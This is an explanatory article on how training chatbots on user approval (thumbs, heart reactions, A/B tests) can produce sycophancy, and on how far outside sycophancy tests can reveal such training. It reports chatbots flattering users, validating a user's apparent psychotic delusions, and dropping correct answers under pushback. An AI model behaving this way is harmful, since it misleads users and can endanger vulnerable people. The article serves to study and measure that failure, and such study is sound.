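# Using sycophancy tests to infer changes in how chatbots are trained on user feedback

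## User-feedback rewards and what outsiders can see of them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that make these chatbots collect user reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and some use these reactions in training. Because people often enjoy hearing that they are right, this training can make a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with, praises or validates a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.

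Developers rarely disclose how much user feedback counts in training. Outsiders can still put the same questions to successive versions of a chatbot, score the answers for sycophancy, and compare the scores. A jump in the score may mean that the company has started to reward answers that users like, but outsiders cannot establish this from the score alone. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how companies train these models and decide which version to release.

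### Post-training and reward signals

A language model is first pre-trained on a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant, and post-training makes it a good one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for ChatGPT. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers written by humans or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system rates them, and each adjustment to the model makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

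A score of this kind is a reward signal, and developers usually combine several. OpenAI said it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is a signal and each w is its weight.

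The weights matter as much as the signals. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on a signal for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the main signal has weight 1 and approval has weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.3w for the frank answer and 0.6 + 0.7w for the flattering one, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.5. Raising w from 0 to 0.4 doesn't change the ranking, but raising it from 0.4 to 0.6, a step half as large, reverses it. The main signal can therefore lose influence even if nobody changes it. Real training is less abrupt than this example, but the size of a change in behaviour is still a poor guide to the size of the change in the weight.

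### From a click to a reward

Users rarely click feedback buttons, and they do so only after reading an answer, so a developer needs a way to score answers that no user has seen. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta did this using the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team assembled a million examples, over-representing hearts so that they made up 10% of the set, and trained a small language model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart, given up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. That estimate is a user-feedback reward, which is a reward signal built from the reactions of a product's users. Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in the same way.

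The team then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle setting and 28% at the highest. The tone became more cheerful, but helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The share of answers containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, because users tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends and the models learned to say goodbye more often. Han and colleagues reported on tone and farewells rather than sycophancy, so their experiment does not show that rewarding hearts makes chatbots more sycophantic. It does show that a user-feedback reward changed a deployed chatbot's manner when the developer kept the rest of the training recipe fixed,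 a comparison that outsiders would like to make but almost never can.

Companies also use clicks to choose between models they have already trained. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the current version or a candidate and compares how the two groups behave. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this in unusual detail for Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each version typically received 10% of traffic for a week, and Meta compared how many users engaged and how much. The clicks in such a test help people decide which model to release, but are not used to adjust any model.

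A reward based on user feedback shapes the model throughout reinforcement learning (roughly 10,000 steps in the experiment with hearts), whereas an A/B test only lets a company choose among the few candidates training has already produced. Still, a company that keeps choosing the candidate users like best will move its chatbot towards whatever users like, even if user reactions never enter the reward.

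User feedback can also shape a chatbot less directly. Nie and colleagues built a model to predict thumbs-up reactions but decided against using it as a direct reward, partly because users often click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Instead, they used its predictions to help rank candidate answers and used the best-ranked answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so user approval still influenced the chatbot through imitation. At Meta AI, the average score from the predictor of hearts on 10,000 fixed prompts tracked the live rate of hearts so closely across ten model versions (a correlation of 0.95) that the team also recommended it as a check before release. The same clicks can serve as a reward, a filter on training examples or a launch metric, and in each case outsiders might see a chatbot that has grown more agreeable.

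### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in which a developer linked sycophancy to user feedback concerns GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had already issued several updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the development of the April update in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates with slightly different recipes, and OpenAI ran A/B tests on a handful of them. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the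 user in over-the-top language.

OpenAI's own account broadly matches this. Its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good, though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had no quantitative evidence against the launch and went ahead.

The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once about absurd flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a provider places before the user's conversation. Users had extracted both versions, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison. The old prompt included the instruction "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic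 flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, at first blamed the old prompt, but Willison added in an update that OpenAI had since confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap.

On Monday 28 April the company started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the earlier model back first and paying users later on 29 April, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The earlier model, a late-March version known internally as GG, was not a clean baseline, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted it among the versions Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meant when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

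OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published on 29 April, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, was more specific but more hedged. It said the update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had "likely" amplified the shift. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in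 some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI named the thumbs data as one part of a combination, but did not say that the data caused the problem. It also left unclear how new their use was, since the first account describes teaching models with thumbs feedback as existing practice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported more bluntly that teams at the company examined HH and found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. If that is accurate, it considerably strengthens the case against user feedback. But the article does not attribute the finding to a named person, and giving weight to liked exchanges could mean either using a reward signal or choosing examples for fine-tuning.

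### Sycophancy and delusion validation

The April episode produced examples of the two behaviours that outside testers mostly look for, sycophancy (as defined above) and delusion validation. As an example of sycophancy, Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that when a user jokingly asked ChatGPT what it thought of opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the plan "has potential". Delusion validation, which means treating a user's delusional belief as true or elaborating on it, can do far more harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

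Researchers define sycophancy differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) limits it to endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief, which excludes errors the model would have made anyway. The cafe example would be hard to fit under this definition because nobody there held a false belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a much broader description in its scoring instructions, under which a model is sycophantic when it "optimizes for user approval at the expense of truth, safety, or appropriate role boundaries". The listed forms include excessive emotional validation.

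The broader wording includes the suspected cause in the definition, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer training from behaviour. A tester who labels an answer sycophantic because the model "optimizes for user approval" has assumed what the test was supposed to find out. Defining sycophancy only by how the answer compares with the facts and the user's interests leaves the cause open.

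### From test scores to a claim about training

Interest in such inferences continued after the rollback because the commercial incentive to make chatbots agreeable remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating, and many users complained that they had lost a companion. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that by October OpenAI was announcing a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had enjoyed in GPT-4o. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo that same month whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An outsider might reasonably want to know whether such pressure has affected the training reward.

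To get there from test scores takes four steps:

1. Measure sycophancy or delusion validation in two versions of the chatbot with the same test.
2. Show that the difference is real, meaning larger than what turns up when one tests the same unchanged model twice.
3. Show that the difference lies in the model and not in the system prompt or some other part of the product around it.
4. Attribute the change in the model to a user-feedback reward and not to anything else that changed in training.

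Each step depends on the ones before it, and the April update could have misled an outsider at several of them. Someone who tested ChatGPT on Saturday and again early on Monday, before the rollback reached their account, might well have recorded a drop in flattery even though only the system prompt had changed and the model was the same. On Tuesday, a free account and a paid one could have been running different models. Comparing HH with GG would have avoided both problems but might still have understated the sycophancy, because GG was itself too agreeable.

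The fourth step is the hardest. Even with a perfect measurement of the difference between HH and GG, a tester would still have had to separate the effects of new feedback signals, memory and fresher data, which were all introduced together. OpenAI had the training records, but it offered only an early assessment of how these changes had combined.

Given time, insiders can learn more than outsiders about what caused a change in a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Staff then compared how reward signals had scored reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned the creatures and outputs for the same tasks that did not. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style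 favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward had never applied.

An outsider could have counted the goblins and perhaps noticed where they clustered, but the decisive comparison needed the reward scores, which only OpenAI had. Public statements are a poor substitute for those scores. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company cares more about whether users get done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It doesn't give the weights in the reward. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes for the April problem and had not arranged for independent verification. That November, Georgetown Law (2025) called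 for audits of training data for "implicit or explicit rewards for agreement or flattery".

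## How far training on user approval produces sycophancy

Training on a reward makes a chatbot more sycophantic if the answers that score highly tend to be sycophantic. The size of this effect is much less obvious than its direction. The size matters because outsiders can only notice a change in the reward if it changes the chatbot's behaviour enough to show up in a test.

### The covariance between sycophancy and reward

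Suppose that before reinforcement learning a model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π₀(y|x). Developers usually train such a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for drifting too far from where it started. If training strikes this balance perfectly, the trained model's probabilities are

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. At β = 0 the model is unchanged, and as β grows, its probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

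Now let g be 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other, so that the average of g is the share of sycophantic answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) proves that training changes this share by exactly Cov(g, exp(β·r)) / Z, where the covariance is over the starting model's own answers. For small β, exp(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the change is approximately

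β · Cov(g, r)

The covariance between sycophancy and reward is p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the starting share of sycophantic answers and Δ is their average reward minus that of other answers. It is positive when sycophantic answers earn more on average.

The exact formula becomes simple when the reward depends only on whether an answer is sycophantic. Training then multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by exp(β·Δ), and the new share is

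p·exp(β·Δ) / (p·exp(β·Δ) + 1 − p)

If the starting share is 30% and β·Δ = 0.5, then exp(0.5) is about 1.65 and the new share is (0.3 × 1.65) / (0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7), or about 41%. The small-β approximation gives a rise of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105, for a new share of 40.5%, which is close enough here.

The same push can raise a model's rate of flattery from 2% to 3.3%, from 50% to 62%, or from 95% to 97%, depending on where the model starts. A model that almost never flatters produces few flattering answers for training to reinforce, and one that nearly always flatters has little room to increase. Two chatbots' scores can therefore rise by different amounts even if their developers changed the reward by the same amount. Converting the scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), helps because in this simple case the log-odds rise by exactly β·Δ wherever the model started. But an outsider can still recover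 only the product, so they can't tell whether the developer increased the reward for flattery or pushed harder on the old reward.

We can also apply the formula to the invented example of the weak business plan, where the frank answer led by 0.2 on the main signal and trailed by 0.4 on approval. With a weight of w on approval, the gap in favour of flattery is 0.4w − 0.2. Suppose the model flatters 30% of the time before reinforcement learning and β is 5. After training, it flatters 14% of the time at w = 0, 26% at w = 0.4 and 34% at w = 0.6. Raising w from 0 to 0.4 nearly doubles the flattery but still leaves it below the original 30%. So adding user feedback can make a chatbot more sycophantic than its predecessor even if reinforcement learning as a whole makes it less sycophantic. Comparing two chatbot versions therefore gives evidence about the effect of the added feedback, while comparing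 one model before and after an entire training stage measures the effect of the whole stage.

When optimisation is strong, average rewards no longer determine whether sycophancy rises or falls, because exp(β·r) gives enormous weight to a few answers with very high rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* includes a construction of this kind. For example, if every sycophantic answer receives a reward of 1, while frank answers receive 0 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time, the sycophantic answers have the higher average (1 against 0.5). At β = 0.2, training raises their share from 30% to 31%. At β = 1, the rare frank answers with a reward of 5 dominate, and the sycophantic share falls to 7%. A developer who only optimises harder on an unchanged reward could therefore turn a rise in sycophancy into a fall.

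The paper also derives the smallest correction that would prevent an increase: a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the simple case above, the right penalty is Δ, which returns the share to 30%. The paper proves this result but does not test it by training a model, and the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Still, the result suggests that if a developer introduced a user-feedback reward together with such a penalty, the change might not show up in a sycophancy score.

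### Where the gap in reward comes from

Developers set Δ indirectly. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts which one they will prefer. This usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). The same formula can be used to calculate the reward gap from how often raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters chose the agreeing answer over the correction 62% of the time, the gap would be about 0.5. With β = 1, this fairly mild preference for agreement would be enough to produce the earlier increase from 30% to 41%.

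However, the average log-odds over such pairs is what counts, and it can favour correction even when agreement wins more often. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, while the remaining tenth (the grossly fawning ones, say) win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement still wins 63% of the time overall, but its average reward is lower than correction's, so gentle optimisation would make agreement rarer.

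The best-known evidence that people prefer agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). According to the summary in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

More recent evidence suggests the preference is weaker and less consistent. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta used a judge model to rate the agreeableness of answers in three public datasets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between answers, and only 1.5 points in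 Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often tied on agreeableness. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared in cases where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate.

The exceptions are large, though. When users made moral or interpersonal claims rated invalid by the judge model, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured it by 2.3 points. Of the raters in these datasets, Arena voters most resemble ordinary chatbot users, so developers who plan to train on clicks should worry about this result.

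There is another reason to expect clicks to be worse than paid annotation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that raters may favour whatever matches their own beliefs, and conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Annotators can rate answers to other people's prompts. Someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT is rating an answer to their own. If the conjecture is right, user-feedback rewards should favour sycophancy more than the rewards in most published experiments do, but the paper doesn't test it. (Clicks also come one at a time and not in pairs, so the Bradley–Terry results don't carry over as they stand. The covariance formula does, because it holds for any reward.)

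The paper tests whether existing reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. The researchers used factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. For the rest, the corrections generally scored higher.

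They then sampled N answers to each prompt from a model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the share of kept answers that were sycophantic rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This result was almost guaranteed mathematically, but not entirely, because the researchers had measured the reward gaps on another model's answers. Selection can have a large effect even at small N. For example, if a reward ranked every sycophantic answer above every frank one, and a model gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time, the highest-reward answer out of four would be sycophantic 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the time.

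A sycophancy score averages over prompts, and the same reward increases sycophancy on some prompts and reduces it on others. Two outsiders who test the same pair of chatbot versions with different prompts could therefore honestly report opposite changes, one an increase and the other a decrease.

### Experiments with a known reward

Training models that differ only in their reward is the cleanest way to learn what that reward does. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the Meta team trained 40 copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a judge model's scores as the reward instead of user reactions. They picked 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote two scoring rubrics for each with the help of another language model. One rubric emphasised the value and the other prioritised its opposite. None of the rubrics that emphasised a value mentioned sycophancy,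 but several described something close to it. The one for supportiveness, for instance, penalised answers that challenge the user's position.

During training the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, the judge model scored each from 1 to 5, and each update made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average. Another run with a neutral rubric served as the baseline. After 1,000 steps the researchers gave every model the same 3,328 test prompts, and a separate grader rated each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

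Nineteen of the 20 runs that emphasised a value ended above the baseline's mean score, and all 20 runs that suppressed one ended below it. Each run that emphasised a value scored higher than its suppressing counterpart, which would happen about once in a million times if both runs in each pair were equally likely to score higher. But the 95% confidence intervals of 38 of the 40 runs overlapped the baseline's.

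Both facts make sense given how small the effect is. The emphasised runs agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers on average, the baseline in 37.9% and the suppressed runs in 36.9%. With 3,328 answers from each of two models, the difference between their rates has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points if the answers are independent. The typical emphasised run is 2 points above the baseline, which is within that margin. To detect a difference of this size four times out of five, a tester would need over 9,000 answers from each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same prompts.

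An outsider comparing two releases of a chatbot is like someone who sees only the baseline and one of these 40 runs. The pattern is unmistakable across 20 pairs, but a commercial chatbot has only one training history. Someone who saw only the run that emphasised mentorship would have got the direction of the effect wrong, because that run scored below the baseline.

An effect of 2 or 3 points may not be typical. The gap between runs that emphasised the chosen values and runs that suppressed them was 0.3 points at step 10, 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, with no sign of levelling off, so a longer run might well have produced a larger gap. But the researchers had chosen those values by searching 3,602 candidates for ones likely to make a judge model prefer sycophantic answers. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, some gaps were positive and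 others negative. For example, emphasising self-expression raised inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations lowered it.

Meta's experiment used heart reactions from real users. Han and colleagues reported no sycophancy test, but several of their side findings bear on how hearts and sycophancy vary together. The predictor of hearts often gave high scores to emotionally rich, empathetic answers, and it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Such a reward does nothing by itself to discourage agreeable falsehoods. The predictor also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users tend not to react well to them. The team tried to filter these cases out of the training data, but this helped little, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

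The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In these settings, much of what a chatbot can do is validate the user, though the increase could also mean that the chatbot had become better company.

Han and colleagues chose hearts over other signals partly because hearts correlated with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations may largely reflect which people like the product anyway, but they show why a company that wants returning users might be drawn to such a reward.

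The models trained on hearts said goodbye more often than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas OpenAI's staff had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going. Both chatbots' training included user reactions, so the manner that training on user approval produces depends on which button the company uses and when people press it.

Even Meta could barely measure how the milder version of its change affected heart reactions. Hearts are so rare that the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% rise ran from under 1% to almost 19%, whereas the share of answers containing "bye" nearly tripled. This is encouraging for outsiders who can read answers but have no access to reaction counts, because a habit learned through a reward can be far easier to detect than a change in the reactions that drove it.

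### Sycophancy before preference alignment

Rewards based on approval can raise sycophancy, but they may not cause most of it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published checkpoints (saved copies) from each stage of training. In these models, preference alignment comes after supervised fine-tuning and uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, and SmolLM3 uses a related method.

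Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on every checkpoint. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, the Perez test measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and ELEPHANT measures validation and other ways of sparing the user's feelings. The table gives the scores as percentages, with higher numbers meaning more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Model | Pre-trained | After SFT | After preference alignment | Final release |
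|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
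| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine cases, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning alone was at least 92% of its score after preference alignment. Preference alignment raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of just 0.3 points. Three of the four increases occurred in OLMo 3, so the source of the preference data seems to matter a good deal.

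These figures are strong evidence that a model can become highly sycophantic without any training on preferences. They are weaker evidence that preference alignment does little, because the 92% figure makes later changes look smaller than they are. A model with no tendency either way scores 50 on the Perez test, so the first 50 points of a score don't indicate sycophancy. Measured from 50 instead of zero, Tülu 3's score after supervised fine-tuning was 83% of its score after preference alignment, not 92%. Its rise from 84.8 to 92.0 looks small because the model was already near the ceiling, but it is a shift of about 0.7 in log-odds, larger than the hypothetical model's shift from 30% to 41%.

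The largest single increase after supervised fine-tuning came during a stage that did not train on user approval. OLMo 3's score on the Perez test rose by 11.7 points in its last stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Yang and colleagues do not explain the increase. An outsider who saw only the versions before and after this stage could easily have wrongly attributed the increase to a reward based on user feedback.

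To find out where the sycophancy came from, Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. They checked that pushing the activity along this direction changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Preference data and fine-tuning data scored about the same per example, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In each model family, the four highest-scoring datasets were all fine-tuning sets.

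More exposure does not necessarily mean more influence, because a model may learn more about agreement from a preference-training example, which contrasts two answers, than from an example to imitate. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, so by this measure the preference data favoured sycophancy, even though benchmark scores often did not rise.

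In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the confusion by separating two behaviours that many studies treat as one. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, and in another, the user objected after the model answered.

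Researchers compared how far a claim in the prompt shifted a model's probabilities (the push) with how far ahead the model's own answer had been (the lead). A claim can only change the answer if the push is at least as large as the lead. Claims in the prompt already swayed every pre-trained model, and a professor's claims had more effect than those of a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ordering but made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. Post-trained models therefore changed their answers less often, even though the push was no smaller. A developer could lower a chatbot's score on a test that counts changed answers just by making the chatbot more confident.

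The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained checkpoint abandoned them more often. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they had been least certain. When the objection named an alternative, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, whereas they followed the same claim on 12% to 52% when it was in the original prompt.

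In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest right after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Preference alignment can therefore increase or reduce it, and supervised fine-tuning alone can produce it.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), by Camila Blank and colleagues, reports that sycophancy in OLMo 3 emerges during DPO, the preference stage of its training. To see whether DPO was responsible, they took the checkpoint from before that stage and trained it with six other methods that learn from positive and negative examples. All six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect training examples had only a weak effect on sycophancy, though the same technique worked well against other unwanted behaviours. The sycophancy apparently did not come only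 from a batch of flattering examples that a developer could find and delete.

This conflicts less with Yang and colleagues than it first appears. They also found that preference alignment raised all three scores in OLMo 3, the only family where all three rose. The disagreement is over how much sycophancy was there before preference alignment. According to Yao and colleagues, Blank's team tested whether models give in to challenges, which pre-trained models mostly don't do. If a benchmark also includes agreement with opinions in the prompt, sycophancy will appear to originate much earlier in training.

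### From open models to commercial chatbots

None of the open pipelines in these studies trains on clicks from live users, and most of the tests use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Still, because supervised fine-tuning can make a model highly sycophantic, it is fairly safe to conclude that a high score on a single version of a commercial chatbot provides very little evidence about whether its developer rewards user approval, and that only a change between versions could provide much.

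The open models are a poor guide to changes between versions. Yang and colleagues compare a model without preference alignment to one with it. ChatGPT's April update replaced one fully trained model with another, and the question was what an additional reward signal had contributed. As the business plan arithmetic showed, a whole stage of preference training, with data that often favours correction, can leave sycophancy unchanged or lower it even when a new signal within that stage raises it.

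Another risk is assuming that supervised fine-tuning involves no user feedback. Meta used predicted thumbs-up reactions to choose fine-tuning examples for its social chatbots, so sycophancy from the fine-tuning stage of a commercial pipeline might itself result from user feedback. Even in the open models the separation is imperfect. Yang and colleagues note that larger commercial models, which had themselves been through preference alignment, wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data. If the open models learned sycophancy from that data, it would appear in the benchmark results as an effect of supervised fine-tuning. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a dataset of human preferences from Stanford and found less sycophancy in it than in either kind of training data, but that is little evidence about the data the commercial models had learned from.

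The experiment most relevant to commercial training would be to train several chatbots with different, known weights on real users' reactions and then test each for sycophancy. Han and colleagues have already done the training, which is the expensive part. Running a standard sycophancy benchmark on their three models would show how much a known user-feedback reward raised the score, which is the figure outsiders most need to infer changes in training from sycophancy scores.

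## What sycophancy and delusion tests measure

Common sycophancy tests measure different behaviours, so how much a user-feedback reward appears to raise sycophancy depends on the test. A chatbot trained on heart reactions might reassure users far more than its predecessor did without agreeing with their political views more often. A political test alone would then show no effect from the training. Four tests show the range, from two-option opinion questions to long conversations with a simulated user who is losing touch with reality.

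### Siding with a stated opinion

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues published a test of whether a model mirrors its user's opinions. In each prompt, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks a contested question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research and offers two answers. In an invented example, a retired rancher who distrusts Washington asks whether the country needs (A) a smaller government or (B) a larger one. The sycophantic answer is A. The model's score is the share of its answers that match the user's views.

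Testers can score this test without deciding how large a government should be. But the model's answer could also match the user's view because the model leans that way whoever is asking. Testers can cancel out such leanings by including users on both sides, so that a model that always chose B would score 50%. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests every topic with three simulated users, one who agrees with a claim, one who disagrees and one who is undecided. It counts the model as sycophantic only if the model's verdict follows the user's position.

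One study tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, over five rounds of conversation. The median rate of mirroring the user's view was 50% when users asked for the model's opinion and 79% when they argued their side without asking. The models and topics were the same, so the 29-point difference comes from how users presented the topic.

Discarding answers with no clear stance, as Yang and colleagues did when they ran the Perez test, can also make a chatbot's score fall when it sides with users more often. If one version sides with the user in 40 of 100 answers, sides against them in 10 and declines to take sides in 50, it scores 80%. If the next version sides with the user in 60, against them in 30 and declines in 10, it scores only 67%. Testers who compare versions should therefore report refusals separately.

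If users reward a chatbot for sharing their politics, the Perez test should detect it, provided the score has room to rise. The open models that Yang and colleagues tested already scored above 90% at release. The test would almost certainly miss the absurd flattery that ChatGPT users complained about in April 2025, because a model choosing between two answers has little chance to praise anyone.

### Abandoning a correct answer

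SycEval, by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, uses mathematical and medical questions with known answers. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, describe and replicate the procedure. After the model answers a question, a challenger disputes the answer in one of four ways. The mildest rebuttal only contradicts the answer. The next adds a claim of expertise, the third also gives a justification, and the strongest adds a fabricated citation. In an invented example, a model correctly answers that 15% of 80 is 12, and the user insists that it is 15. In the strongest version, the user also claims to teach mathematics, gives a faulty derivation and cites a textbook that doesn't exist.

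A separate language model, called a judge model, then marks both answers against the reference. Fanous and colleagues call a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy and a change from wrong to right "progressive" sycophancy. Their overall rate includes both. Yang and colleagues focused on the regressive kind, since correcting a mistake is not clearly a fault.

The choice matters a good deal. Pulipaka and colleagues put 400 questions to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and challenged each answer with the strongest rebuttal. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, 40 answers changed between right and wrong, a rate of 10%. But 21 of the changes were from wrong to right, so the regressive changes came to less than 5% of the questions. (With GPT-4o as the grader, the same answers produced 93 apparent changes.)

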